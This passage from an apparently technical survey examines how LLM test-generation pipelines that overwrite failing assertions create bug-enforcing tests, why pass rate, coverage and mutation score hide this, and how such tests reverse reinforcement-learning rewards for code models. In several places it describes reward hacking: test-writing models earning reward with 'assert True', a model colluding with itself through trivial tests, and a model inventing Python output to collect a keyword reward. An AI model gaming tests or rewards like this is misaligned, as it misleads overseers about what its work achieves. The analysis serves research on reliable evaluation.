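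Overwriting turns every fault-revealing assertion with an exact expected value into a fault-enforcing one, as in the leap-year example. This part of its effect can be deduced without an experiment.

Applying this to Copilot's tests for the student programs would turn all 194 fault-revealing suites into fault-enforcing ones, if they failed because of wrong values and not crashes. With the 12 that were already fault-enforcing, that would make 206 of the 287 suites, or 72%. In the study by Charoosaei and colleagues, most of the fault-revealing assertions had already had several chances to change, so fewer were left to overwrite. Under the same assumption, overwriting them would raise the fault-enforcing share from 16.9% to at least 19.4% in SciPy, from 8.4% to 10.8% in Qiskit and from 16.9% to 21.6% in pandas.

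The effect of overwriting is harder to predict for tests that failed on both versions. Such a test becomes fault-enforcing if the fault affects the value being checked; otherwise it becomes a correct test that passes on both versions. The three projects had 4,763 of these tests, far more than the 626 that revealed a fault, so they would largely determine whether overwriting left a team with mostly useful regression tests or with many more tests that record bugs. Finding out would require overwriting the failing assertions in one copy of the first drafts, leaving them alone in another, and running both copies on the corrected programs.

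## Why do pass rate, coverage and mutation score not show the loss?

Few evaluations of test generators run the tests on a corrected version of the program. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026) reviewed 16 studies of how well language models write tests. All 16 reported how many tests compiled or passed, and 15 reported coverage. Only five reported a mutation score, and four counted the real bugs the tests found. Just one considered that the code shown to the model might already contain a bug. Zhao and colleagues trace these choices to older tools such as EvoSuite, which recorded a program's behaviour. Researchers presumed that the program was correct, so they saw little sense in looking for existing bugs and measured other things.

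A test suite that enforces a bug can have perfect pass rate, coverage and mutation scores. For example, suppose two suites test the faulty leap-year function, whose body is `return year % 4 == 0;`, for the years 2023, 2024, 1900 and 2000. One suite contains the correct expected values, and the other contains values recorded from the function. They differ only for 1900, where the recorded value is `true`.

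| | Correct values | Recorded values |
|---|---|---|
| Tests that pass on the faulty function | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Line and branch coverage | 100% | 100% |
| Mutants detected | 4 of 4, without the failing test | 4 of 4 |
| Tests that pass on the corrected function | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 |

The recorded suite looks as good or better in the first three rows. Only the last row shows the loss, and filling it in requires a corrected function.

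### Pass rate

Overwriting the expected value guarantees that a test passes, provided the program behaves the same way on every run. In this example, it raises the pass rate from 75% to 100% by spoiling the only test that had found the bug. If the function were correct and one expected value were wrong, overwriting would raise the pass rate by the same amount but improve the test.

The pass rate before repair is more informative than the pass rate afterward, because it measures how often the model's expected values agree with the program. Overwriting those values removes this information unless the pipeline also reports how many it changed.

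Researchers often present the pass rate as a measure of correctness. Zhao and colleagues recommend reading it as a measure of efficiency, since a high rate means the generator wasted little effort on unusable tests. A high rate doesn't show that the tests check anything. For example, the assertion `assertTrue(true)`, which Li and colleagues used as a baseline, passes whenever the test prefix runs without crashing.

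### Coverage

A coverage tool records which lines and branches run, so a test's expected value does not affect the coverage figure. *Comparing Mutation Coverage Against Branch Coverage in an Industrial Setting* (2021) lists four steps by which a test reveals a fault. The test runs the faulty code, the code puts the program into a wrong state, the wrong state affects the output, and the test detects the wrong output. Line and branch coverage measure only the first step.

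A call to `isLeapYear(1900)` completes the first three steps, because the function runs, computes `true` where it should compute `false`, and returns the result. Whether the test fails then depends only on the expected value, which overwriting changes.

Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026), in *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*, measured how often a test makes a faulty program produce a wrong output but still passes. They collected faulty programs that five models had written for four sets of coding tasks, removed faults that almost any test would reveal, and kept the 6,066 hardest. In their terms, a test triggers a fault if the faulty program's output differs from the reference solution's. It detects the fault if the output also differs from the test's expected value.

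Hamidi and colleagues then drew tests from a large generated pool until each suite matched the whole pool's statement coverage, branch coverage or mutation score. The suites triggered 32.9%, 38.9% and 32.2% of the faults respectively, but detected only about 1% to 2%. The tests therefore accepted the wrong output for more than nine in ten of the faults they triggered. Hamidi and colleagues attribute this mainly to incorrect oracles. Detection rates would have been higher with easier faults, but the gap shows that high coverage does little to ensure that expected values are correct.

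Coverage tools also cannot show that a rule is missing, because they only measure code that exists. Two tests, for 2023 and 2024, reach both outcomes of the faulty function's single condition, so branch coverage is 100%. The corrected function has three conditions with six outcomes, and the same two tests reach only three. In *An Empirical Study on Mutation, Statement and Branch Coverage Fault Revelation*, Titcheu Chekam, Papadakis and colleagues (2017) use the name "Clean Program Assumption" for the belief that a suite will have similar coverage on the faulty and fixed versions. They found that this does not always hold.

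Even a test that fails on an incorrect assertion can add to coverage. Shi, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Coverage and Mutation*, studied 14,320 tests that GPT-5.4 and three other models wrote for complex Java functions. Incorrect assertions were involved in 15.6% of the test failures. Shi and colleagues also describe a stricter measure, checked coverage, which counts only the lines that influence an assertion. A test that checks nothing would add nothing to checked coverage, but `assertTrue(isLeapYear(1900))` and `assertFalse(isLeapYear(1900))` would add the same amount, since both depend on the same line.

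### Mutation score

Mutation testing involves the assertions, because a suite detects a mutant only if some test fails. However, *A Theoretical Framework for Understanding Mutation-Based Testing Methods* (2016) points out that the method relies on differences between the mutants and the original program. It does not compare them with a correct program or a specification.

The mutation operators in MUTGEN's evaluation would make four mutants of the faulty leap-year function. The table shows which recorded tests fail on each one, and on the corrected function:

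| Version of the function | Recorded tests that fail |
|---|---|
| `return year * 4 == 0;` | 2024, 1900, 2000 |
| `return year % 4 != 0;` | all four |
| `return true;` | 2023 |
| `return false;` | 2024, 1900, 2000 |
| Corrected function | 1900 |

The suite detects all four mutants, so its mutation score is 100%. It also rejects the bug fix in the same way. If someone added the corrected function to the list of mutants, it would count as a detected mutant.

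For some bugs, a mutation tool would generate the corrected program as one of its mutants. The date-checking function that Wang and colleagues use as their example rejects days in April for which `day < 1`. One of its mutants uses `day <= 1`, which wrongly rejects 1 April. If the programmer had written `day <= 1` by mistake, the same operator would change `<=` to `<` and produce the correct function as a mutant.

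If the first tests missed this mutant, MUTGEN would show it to the model with the instruction to "Analyze the live mutant to identify the defects". The mutant correctly accepts 1 April, so a test can detect it only by requiring that date to be invalid. The model might instead write the correct assertion, `assertTrue(validDate("04-01-2025"))`, but this would fail on the faulty function. The repair prompt would then instruct the model to replace `assertTrue` with `assertFalse`. The repaired test would pass, detect the mutant and raise the mutation score.

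Mutation testing also requires the unchanged program to pass every test, so the best evidence of a bug, a failing test, must be removed first. In the suite with correct values, this removes the test for 1900. The other three tests still detect all four mutants, so both suites score 100%. For this reason, Zhao and colleagues consider mutation scores meaningless for buggy code and did not calculate them.

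Zhao and colleagues' results support using mutation score when the code is correct. When models generated tests from the fixed versions of 318 Java methods, those with higher average mutation scores tended to produce tests that could detect more of the real bugs, with a correlation of 0.86. Average branch coverage correlated equally strongly with bug detection. Both relationships were weak among test suites from a single model, so the measures were better at ranking models than at identifying a model's best suites.

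When the models were given the buggy methods, coverage correlated only weakly with bug detection in every comparison. *LLM-Based Test Generation* sensibly concludes that researchers should interpret these measures according to the task but need not abandon them.

### What MUTGEN's scores measure

MUTGEN reached a mutation score of 89.5% on 104 programming exercises from HumanEval-Java and 89.1% on 100 harder problems from LeetCode, a coding-practice site. EvoSuite scored 69.5% and 58.9% on the two sets, and a plainer prompt to the model MUTGEN uses scored 77.9% and 69.9%. Wang and colleagues left out exercises on which both MUTGEN and EvoSuite reached 100%, so scores on the full sets would be higher.

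Coverage would not have shown most of these differences, since every method's tests ran more than 95% of the lines on average. For one exercise, a model's tests ran every line and branch but detected only 4% of the mutants. Wang and colleagues therefore had good reason to prefer the mutation score for comparing how closely the tests check a program.

Wang and colleagues assume that the code under test is correct, and their choice of programs makes this assumption mostly harmless. HumanEval-Java consists of solutions to published exercises. The LeetCode programs came from two GitHub collections of solutions, which they treat as ground truth. Their selection steps removed programs that did not compile but did not check for wrong answers. If all the solutions are correct, the program's output is always the right expected value, so overwriting an assertion's expected value with that output can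 correct a mistake but never introduce one.

The scores of about 89% therefore measure how well the tests would protect a correct program against small changes. MUTGEN might score just as well on a faulty program, because a tool can mutate a faulty program as easily as a correct one, and the repair prompt would change the expected values to match the fault. Wang and colleagues plan to try MUTGEN on Defects4J, the collection of real Java bugs. That would test it on more realistic code, but a mutation score calculated on the buggy versions would have the same limitation.

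### Weak assertions and wrong assertions

Besides producing wrong assertions, which reject the correct outcome, repair can weaken an assertion so that it accepts outcomes it should reject. Mutation testing is good at detecting this weakening. Li and colleagues studied weakening in the experiment described earlier, in which models supplied the missing assertion in 500 tests from 38 Java projects.

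One of the methods Li and colleagues compared was ChatAssert, which sends failure messages back to the model and asks it to fix the assertion. In *CHATASSERT*, Hayet, Scott and d'Amorim, who designed the tool, state that this kind of repair assumes a bug-free program. They thought ChatAssert was less likely than tools that record the program's state to make assertions too strict. The results of Li and colleagues point to the opposite danger, that the assertions become too lenient.

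Their main measure is called Kill Golden. To "kill" a mutant is to detect it, and the "golden" assertion is the one that the project's developers wrote. For each test, the score is:

```
mutants detected with the generated assertion
---------------------------------------------
mutants detected with the developers' assertion
```

The top line counts only mutants in the behaviour that the developers' test exercises. A generated assertion that fails on the current program scores zero, and one that detects more mutants than the developers' assertion can score above 100%. Li and colleagues averaged the scores over the 362 tests for which mutation testing worked and the developers' assertion detected at least one mutant.

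This average combines how often a method produces a passing assertion with how strong the assertion is. To separate the two, Li and colleagues also calculated the score on only the tests that every language-model method completed successfully, which numbered 152 for Qwen3-Coder-30B and 183 for GPT-5-mini.

| Model and method | Pass rate | Kill Golden, all tests | Kill Golden, shared tests |
|---|---|---|---|
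| Qwen3-Coder-30B, single prompt | 55.0% | 50.76% | 92.77% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B, ChatAssert | 68.4% | 59.00% | 87.54% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B, DCAware | 80.8% | 73.20% | 93.72% |
| GPT-5-mini, single prompt | 61.4% | 54.58% | 91.65% |
| GPT-5-mini, ChatAssert | 73.2% | 61.56% | 86.31% |
| GPT-5-mini, DCAware | 88.2% | 78.17% | 92.83% |

ChatAssert passed more often than a single prompt and had a higher mutation score over all the tests, because it completed more of them. On the tests that both methods completed, however, its score was about five percentage points lower with each model. `assertTrue(true)` scored about 40% on these tests, because some mutants made the test fail before it reached the assertion. With that baseline subtracted, ChatAssert's assertions contributed about a tenth less to the score than those from a single prompt.

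In the earlier connection-pool example, ChatAssert ended with `assertNotNull(cm)`, which checks only that the object managing the connections exists. Mutation testing would expose this weakness, because the assertion would still pass if a mutant stopped that object from storing any connections.

Repeated repair may not explain the whole difference. ChatAssert's prompts also contain summaries of the code and sometimes examples of similar tests, and these could also affect the assertions. Assertions that took more rounds to pass were weaker, but their tests were probably harder to begin with.

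A repair can also produce exactly the assertion a developer would write. In one test from Hayet and colleagues, a function combines the sets {a, b} and {b, c, d} into one collection, and the developers' assertion expects five elements. ChatAssert produced this number only when it could use the results of failing test runs. In a sample of 500 tests, its first assertion matched the developers' for 45% of tests with this kind of repair and 35% without it.

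Suppose a bug made the function drop the second *b* and return four elements. Exact overwriting could then produce `assertEquals(4, flattened.size())`. This assertion is as strict as the developers' version and would detect any mutant that changed the number of elements, so its mutation score could be just as high. But it is wrong, and it would fail once someone fixed the bug.

Li and colleagues could not observe this effect because they assumed the current program was correct. They measured only weakening and left programs with hidden bugs to future work.

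The DCAware method avoids weakening assertions by giving the model better information before it writes them. It shows the model a condensed version of the relevant code, and the model lists the values to look up. DCAware then runs the test, pauses it where the assertion will go, and reads those values with a debugger. The model writes one assertion, which is not repaired afterwards.

In one test of a web server, a list of all the local variables gave only the memory address of the server's response. From this list, the model generated an assertion that detected neither of the two mutants that the developers' assertion caught. With DCAware, the model queried the response's status, which was 400 (bad request), and generated an assertion that detected both mutants.

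DCAware solves the problem of weak assertions, but it could make wrong ones easier to produce. A model testing the faulty leap-year function could request the value of `isLeapYear(1900)`, get `true` and write `assertTrue`. The assertion would pass on the first attempt, so a count of repaired assertions would not include it.

### Running the tests on two versions

Running each test on both a faulty and a corrected version, as in the experiments described earlier, exposes wrong assertions. Charoosaei and colleagues note that in other evaluations a test usually scores well if it passes and covers the changed code, and a fault-enforcing test does both. In the leap-year example, three tests in each suite pass on both versions. The fourth is fault-revealing in the suite with correct values and fault-enforcing in the suite with recorded values.

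Both results are needed because a test that is wrong about both versions also fails on the faulty one, which alone could look like a detected bug. Zhao and colleagues therefore count a bug as detected only if a test is fault-revealing.

A developer looking for an unknown bug has no corrected version of the code, but researchers evaluating a test generator can usually get one. Defects4J contains 854 bugs with their fixes, and a company could use its own past bug fixes, generating tests from the code before a fix and running them on the code after it.

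Existing mutation benchmarks could also serve this purpose. Wang and colleagues generated tests from solutions presumed correct and ran them on 3,044 mutants. To reverse the procedure, one would give MUTGEN a mutant as the program to test, let it repair the assertions as usual, and run the finished tests on the original solution. Any test that passed on the mutant and failed on the original would be fault-enforcing.

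## What does a repaired test reward when it grades generated code?

In a software project, a wrong expected value causes little trouble until someone fixes the bug it records, but in reinforcement learning it affects the model immediately, because training makes programs that pass the tests more likely. The main concern is then reward validity, the degree to which a higher reward means that the code does what the task requires. For a repaired test, this depends on which program supplied the recorded output.

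Suppose a model reads the full leap-year rule and writes eight candidate programs. Three are correct, and five omit the century rule. The tests cover the years 2023, 2024, 1900 and 2000, and a candidate earns a reward of 1 if it passes all four and 0 otherwise. The candidates disagree only about 1900, so the expected value for that year determines which candidates earn the reward.

### Whose output does the test record?

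If the pipeline repairs the tests separately for each candidate, it compares each program with its own output, so a pass means only that the program gave the same answer twice. All eight candidates pass, including the five faulty ones. Repair rules that record exceptions, like those in TestART and YATE, could let even a program that crashes pass.

A pipeline could instead repair the tests on one candidate and use them to grade the others. A program then passes if it returns the same results as that candidate on the tested inputs. The tests are correct if the candidate is, but if it omits the century rule, the expected result for 1900 is `true`, so the three correct programs fail and the five faulty ones pass.

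Using the most common output avoids relying on a single candidate. *Entropy-Regularized Rank-Masked Policy Optimization for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning in Code Generation* (2026) presents a reward that scores each candidate by how often its output on generated inputs matches the most common output. In the leap-year example, five of the eight programs wrongly return `true` for 1900, so the faulty programs again score higher. The paper acknowledges that programs with a shared bug can score high, and that a correct program can score low if most of the others are wrong.

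Finally, the pipeline can record the output of a reference solution that someone has checked. A pass then means that the candidate agrees with the reference solution on the tested inputs. The grade can still be wrong if the reference solution has a bug, the task allows several correct outputs, or the tests miss an important input. Without a year such as 1900, for example, all eight candidates would pass.

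*The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes a check on the test suites for tasks in which a model must fix a bug in an existing project. Each suite must be fault-revealing, which means it fails on the buggy code and passes on the fixed version. An agent repairs suites that don't meet this requirement, but it cannot succeed by making a test expect the buggy behavior, because that test would fail on the fixed version.

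### From rewards to changes in the model

Many training systems use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method that compares each candidate with others written for the same task. It calculates an advantage for each one:

```
advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation
```

A positive advantage makes the model more likely to write similar programs, and a negative one makes it less likely. With the correct test, three candidates earn 1 and five earn 0. The mean is 0.375 and the standard deviation is 0.484, so each right program has an advantage of (1 − 0.375) / 0.484 = 1.29. The other sources of the expected value give these results:

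| Expected value for 1900 | Three right programs | Five faulty programs |
|---|---|---|
| From the rule or a correct reference solution | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| Recorded from a faulty candidate | −1.29 | +0.77 |
| Recorded from the majority | −1.29 | +0.77 |
| Recorded separately for each candidate | 0 | 0 |

Recording a faulty candidate's output in the tests exactly reverses the training signal. Repairing the tests separately for each candidate makes every reward equal the mean, which wastes the computation but doesn't push the model towards the bug. The standard deviation is then zero too, but implementations add a small constant to avoid dividing by zero.

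Partial credit would not help here. Suppose the reward were the share of tests passed, and only the test for 1900 were wrong. The right programs would earn 0.75 and the faulty ones 1, but dividing by the standard deviation scales up this small difference, so the advantages would again be −1.29 and +0.77. Some variants of GRPO leave out the division, which would make the reversed update smaller. Partial credit would help if the candidates also differed on other tests whose expected values were right.

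*Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping* (2026) argues that generated tests inevitably contain errors, so rewards should tolerate those errors better. The leap-year example shows why this tolerance must still hold when rewards are compared within the group.

The damage also depends on whether the faulty programs share a bug. Suppose a task has a numerical answer, and three of eight candidates get it right while the other five each return a different wrong number. A test recorded from one of the five would pass only that program, giving it an advantage of +2.65. The other seven, including the three correct ones, would each get −0.38. If the pipeline picked the source program at random, correct programs would get +0.25 on average. If all five faulty programs shared one bug, correct programs would instead get −0.32 on average. Grading by a random candidate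 can therefore push training toward correct programs even when most candidates are wrong, provided that their mistakes differ.

All of these figures follow from the formula, so they describe a single update and not the result of a training run.

### Random and systematic errors

Let *f* be the rate at which wrong programs pass and *g* the rate at which right programs fail. A right program then earns 1 − *g* on average and a wrong one earns *f*, so the expected gap between them is 1 − *f* − *g*. The gap shows how much the reward still favours correct code:

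| Test for the leap-year task | *f* | *g* | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Correct, but with 10% of verdicts flipped at random | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Repaired separately for each candidate | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Recorded from a faulty candidate | 1 | 1 | −1 |

In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) worked out how the gap, which they call *J*, affects training with GRPO. They show that the average advantages of right and wrong programs differ by *J*/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. With the correct test, this difference is 2.07. Flipping 10% of the verdicts at random reduces it to 1.63, so the model still learns to favor right programs, but more slowly.

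In their simplest model, *p* is the chance that the model writes a wrong program for a given task, and η sets the speed of learning. Over time, *p* changes at this rate:

```
dp/dt = −η · (J / σ) · p² · (1 − p)²
```

Everything to the right of the minus sign is positive except possibly *J*. If *J* is positive, wrong programs become rarer. If it is negative, they come to dominate, and if it is zero, training pushes their share neither up nor down. Rad and colleagues tested this by adding random errors to the rewards of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model that was learning to write Python. As predicted, accuracy on new tasks rose when *J* was positive and fell when it was negative.

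The theory also predicts that random errors change only the speed of learning as long as *J* stays positive, so longer training can make up for them. But real training runs are finite, so slower learning can lower the final score. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty rewards, reports that the model in this experiment scored 20.8 with clean rewards. With *J* at 0.3, it scored 16.0 when most errors rejected correct programs and 14.6 when most accepted incorrect ones.

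Unlike random error, a recorded bug gives the same wrong verdict every time. Suppose a training set has 1,000 tasks, and the tests for 50 of them contain a recorded bug that reverses every verdict, while the other 950 are always graded correctly. Averaged over the whole set, *f* and *g* are both 5% and the gap is 0.9. Random errors at the same rates would do little harm, because each task would get a reversed verdict about once in 20 visits and the other 19 would outweigh it. With recorded bugs, the 50 tasks get the wrong verdict on every visit, so their gap is −1 and longer training makes the model worse at them.

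### How much random error can training tolerate?

The experiment closest in form to a recorded bug used random errors. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained models on 374 short Python tasks with three tests each. They flipped test results in four ways, two of which resemble the leap-year example. One reversed every test result for every candidate in a group, which negates each advantage. The other reversed the result of one test for all the candidates, as a wrong `true` for 1900 does.

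When whole groups were reversed, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model lost less than one percentage point at error rates up to 20% and about two points at 30%, but its performance dropped substantially at 40%. These averages came from only a few runs, so the true losses could be larger. Reversing single tests for the whole group 10% of the time also did little harm, with a best score of 0.893 compared with 0.900 for clean rewards.

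Plesner and colleagues drew new errors each time the model attempted a task. A task with a reversed reward on one attempt would probably have a correct one on the next. They state that these experiments do not model persistent blind spots, so their tolerance figures don't apply to a wrong value that stays in a test file.

They also replaced test execution with language models that predicted whether each test would pass. The judges' errors depended on the code, as a recorded bug's errors do. The best score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter judge. The smaller judge probably also made more errors, so the drop can't be attributed to the pattern of errors alone.

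### What happens when the error is systematic?

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models to add and subtract decimal numbers, using a checker that was perfect except for specific errors they built in. When the checker rejected correct answers in a common format, the models learned to use another format and caught up. Accepting wrong answers did more lasting damage. Gupta and Joshi report that when any answer containing the word "Certainly" earned the reward, accuracy stalled at 64.3%, compared with 85.6% for an error-free reward. When the word was "python", accuracy fell to 0.6% because the model learned to write Python-like code and invent its output.

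The checker's initial error rate didn't predict these results. One comparison used two versions of a checker, one that accepted answers within a certain distance on either side of the right number and one that accepted them on only one side. The one-sided version accepted fewer wrong answers at the start but led to worse performance, apparently because it kept pushing the model in one direction.

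Egashira and colleagues found that training collapsed when the model already produced the rewarded pattern often and the pattern correlated with wrong answers. Omitting the century rule meets both conditions, since five of the eight candidates omit it and all five are wrong. By this reasoning, training on a test that requires the bug should make the model worse at the leap-year task. It is less clear whether the harm would spread to other tasks, because the word "python" was rewarded on every problem, and omitting the century rule is rewarded on only one. The study covered only arithmetic and left code generation to future work.

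### Training on a model's own mistakes

Rewarding a model for matching wrong reference answers is closer to rewarding it for matching recorded bugs, because each wrong answer rewards a particular mistake. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 12,769 mathematics problems whose reference answers were its own earlier errors. It scored 8.5 to 10 points lower on three groups of benchmarks than the same model trained on correct answers. Even making 10% of the answers wrong lowered scores by about 1.5 points.

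The average reward during training was 149% higher with the wrong answers than with the correct ones. The model already tended to make these mistakes, so it could easily earn the reward by repeating them. Zhu and Kang call this a confirmation bias loop. A team watching only the reward would have thought that training on the wrong answers was going better.

On a single attempt, the model trained entirely on wrong answers still beat the untrained model, by about as much as a model rewarded only for putting its answer in the required box. But when given several attempts, it solved fewer problems than the untrained model.

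*Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes wrong reference answers that the model can produce from ones that it can't. If no candidate matches the reference answer, every reward is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. If some candidates match a wrong reference answer, training reinforces them. The paper creates the second case by replacing correct reference answers with wrong ones that the model had just generated. This is the equivalent, for math problems, of recording a faulty program's output and using it to grade other programs.

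They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 800 problems and averaged its scores on six mathematics benchmarks. Before training, the average was 24.8.

| Share of wrong reference answers | Answers the model can't produce | The model's own wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5 | 38.2 |
| 50% | 36.1 | 35.5 |
| 90% | 36.2 | 21.7 |

At 90%, training on its own mistakes left the model worse than before. At 50%, the two kinds of error had nearly the same effect in mathematics, but on three benchmarks from other fields the model averaged 49.1 after training on its own mistakes and 57.2 after training on the other kind.

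Accuracy on the problems with wrong reference answers also rose early in training and fell behind only later. The early rise probably occurred because the model applied what it had learned from the other problems. A few recorded bugs in a large set of good tests might therefore do limited damage, especially in a short training run. This is an inference for code, because Yang and colleagues worked with mathematics.

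Zhu and Kang also provide direct evidence about faulty reference programs. They trained five models, with 32 to 685 billion parameters, to turn questions into database queries. The reward depended on whether a model's query returned the same result as a reference query written by a person, so the expected output came from running a program. They checked 600 of these tasks and corrected 372. Models trained on the corrected tasks were 5.7 to 12.1 points more accurate than models trained on the originals. Training went through the tasks ten times, and the errors in the originals were the same each time, so this tests the effect of persistent error. However, people made these errors, and the models may not have shared them.

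Knowing how often the reward is wrong doesn't solve the problem. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) adjusts training for known error rates, assuming that errors are random. Zhu and Kang tried another correction of this type on wrong answers taken from the model's own errors, and it brought no consistent improvement even with the true error rate. Such a correction can allow for 5% of the rewards being wrong, but undoing a recorded bug would require knowing which tasks contain one.

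### Letting the majority decide

In mathematics, rewards based on majority answers can be mostly correct even when most of those answers are wrong. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which only 37% of the majority answers were right at the start of training, but 92% of the rewards were. Wrong answers tended to differ from one another, so most of them didn't match a wrong majority and correctly received no reward.

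Programs seem more likely to share their mistakes. *Majority Voting for Code Generation* (Launer, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on programming problems with the benchmark's own test inputs. In one version, the expected output for each input was the most common output among the sampled programs. Training raised the average share of correct programs from 30.8% to nearly 37%, but the share of problems the model solved at least once in 64 attempts fell from 48.9% to 46.6%. That fall is within the margin of error, but all four of the paper's training runs on the full benchmark showed a fall.

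Launer and colleagues attribute the lack of progress on harder problems to wrong programs that agreed with each other and were rewarded for it, which reinforced the errors. This is the best available observation of recorded outputs being used to reward code. It also shows that the practice can help on average, because the majority is often right.

The leap-year group shows how an error could become permanent. Five of its eight programs are faulty, so the majority test rewards the bug, and the next group might contain six faulty programs and a later one eight. At that point every program passes, the advantages are zero, and no correct program is left to reveal the mistake. If the group had started with five correct programs and three faulty ones, the same process would have removed the bug.

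*When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) reports a similar cycle in an actual training run. A model trained on its own majority answers improved at first and then got rapidly worse, while the accuracy of those answers kept falling. Performance stabilised when the researchers excluded the wrong majority answers, which suggests that they were the main cause of the decline.

### Wrong and weak tests in code training

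*AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) reports that adding two kinds of problem with unreliable tests to the training set harmed code training. The model either settled early on a poor strategy or collapsed. In the first kind, the official solution failed the supplied tests or nobody could confirm that the tests were right. In the second, the tests were too weak to reject wrong programs. The paper suggests that tests which reject correct code lead the model to abandon correct algorithms. A test that records a bug would also reject correct code, and it would reward code that reproduces the bug.

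*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) found much less harm from weak tests. Of the sampled programs, 8.82% earned a reward but failed a stricter suite, and only about half of those were actually wrong. The share of such programs did not grow during training in three model families. This matches Rad and colleagues' theory, since the tests still favoured correct programs on average and *J* was well above zero.

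Weakening an assertion to `assertNotNull(isLeapYear(1900))` lets all eight candidates pass, so the test gives no extra reward for implementing the century rule but doesn't penalise it. Overwriting the expected value with a faulty output does penalise it, so the encouraging results for weak tests apply better to weakened assertions than to overwritten ones.

None of these experiments repaired tests and then used them to train a model, so the harm a real repair pipeline would cause remains unmeasured. A group like the one in the example is certain to produce reversed advantages. Judging by the experiments with wrong reference answers, lasting harm is likely if such groups are common.

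### What does the test writer learn?

Some systems also train a model to write the tests. If that model is rewarded whenever its test passes, it can easily earn the reward by predicting what the program returns and asserting that value, correct or not, or by asserting almost nothing. Either way, it learns to write from the start the kind of test that assertion repair would otherwise produce later.

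Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ZeroCoder*, recognised the second problem. Their system trains one model in two roles, a coder and a tester, without any trusted solutions or tests. It runs all the programs against all the tests, selects a group of programs that are probably right and rewards tests that pass on one of them. The researchers note that a tester could earn this reward with `assert True`. They therefore add a bonus for the share of mutants that the test detects. For a test that runs, the total is:

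```
reward = (1 if the test passes on the selected program, otherwise 0)
         + λ · (share of mutants detected)
```

The weight λ rises from 1 to 1.5 during training. The bonus makes `assert True` less attractive, but it doesn't help if the selected program is faulty. Suppose the system selects a program without the century rule, and take the four mutants from the earlier mutation-testing example. At the start of training, three possible tests would earn:

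| Test | Passes on the faulty program | Mutants detected | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| `assert True` | yes | 0 of 4 | 1.00 |
| 1900 is a leap year | yes | 3 of 4 | 1.75 |
| 1900 is not a leap year | no | 1 of 4 | 0.25 |

The wrong assertion receives the highest reward, and the correct one receives less than a test that checks nothing. These figures are calculated from the formula, not measured. In practice, the selected programs must have been correct often enough for training to work, because it improved both roles. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model improved by 14.5% at code generation and 15.6% at test generation, relative to its scores before training.

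Fan and colleagues found that a fixed rule for selecting programs became less reliable as the coder and tester changed. Readjusting the rule with as few as ten problems that had trusted answers raised the gains to 21.6% and 24.3%.

*Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that a 14-billion-parameter model improved about as much when a 4-billion-parameter model, already trained to write tests, supplied its rewards as it did with trusted tests. Tests written by a model can therefore be good rewards if the model has learned to write accurate ones.

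A test writer that sees the candidate's code can cheat more easily. *Code-A1* (2026) describes how a single model that writes both programs and tests can collude with itself by writing trivial tests, because the reward for passing them makes up for any penalty for weak testing. But a tester that can't see the code may miss bugs specific to that program. *Code-A1* therefore trains two separate models, rewarding the coder for passing tests and the tester for exposing defects. Copying a program's output would no longer increase the tester's reward, but writing wrong assertions that fail correct programs could, so the reward also has to depend on whether the tests are valid.

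*Information-Gain Rewards over Diversity-Pruned Tests* (2026) bases the tester's reward on mutual information, which is how much a test's verdicts reveal about which programs are correct. A test that every program passes reveals nothing, so `assert True` no longer earns a reward.

Mutual information alone would still reward a test that records a bug. In the leap-year group, a test that expects `true` for 1900 fails all three correct programs and passes all five faulty ones. Its verdicts are reversed, but they still separate the two kinds of program perfectly, so it carries as much information as the correct test. The method therefore also requires that programs that pass tend to be more correct than programs that fail. The recorded test fails this requirement, so it gets no reward. To check this, the system needs trusted tests that show which programs are correct.

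## Do code-training pipelines take expected outputs from running code?

Many code-training pipelines do, but they usually record the outputs from the start. Their builders ask a model only for test inputs, run one or more programs on them and store the results. In other pipelines, a model also writes the expected values, and the builders discard tests or whole problems when a program's output differs. None of the training pipelines described below overwrites a failing assertion.

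A wrong value does the same damage whether a pipeline recorded it from the start or wrote it over a model's assertion. But overwriting also discards evidence of an error. If a model expects `false` for 1900 and the program returns `true`, one of them must be wrong, and overwriting the assertion removes the contradiction. A pipeline that only records the output of a single program never produces such a contradiction, because it has no second value to compare.

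### Running human solutions

Programming contests are a convenient source of training problems because correct solutions are often public, although the official tests are mostly private. In *HARDTESTGEN*, He, Choi and colleagues (2025) used such solutions to build HardTests, a set of 26,600 problems. GPT-4o wrote test inputs, or short programs that generate them, and a function that checks whether each input obeys the problem's rules. He and colleagues then ran up to eight human solutions per problem and accepted the outputs if two solutions agreed on more than 90% of the inputs. About a quarter of the problems needed more than a simple text comparison, for example because the order of the results didn't matter. For these, GPT-4o also wrote a function that checks whether two outputs are equivalent.

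Requiring two solutions to agree is sensible because reference solutions can be wrong. In 2023, the developers of EvalPlus, an extended version of the HumanEval programming exercises, found errors in HumanEval's reference solutions. If a dataset already has tests, its builders can use the reference solution to check them. *CodeScaler* (2026) describes a training set that drops a problem if its official solution fails any test, without the builders deciding whether the solution or the test was wrong.

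He and colleagues also audited the tests in two older datasets, TACO and CodeContests. They had models write programs for 1,253 contest problems and compared each dataset's verdicts with those of the contest sites' official tests. The table gives averages over four levels of difficulty:

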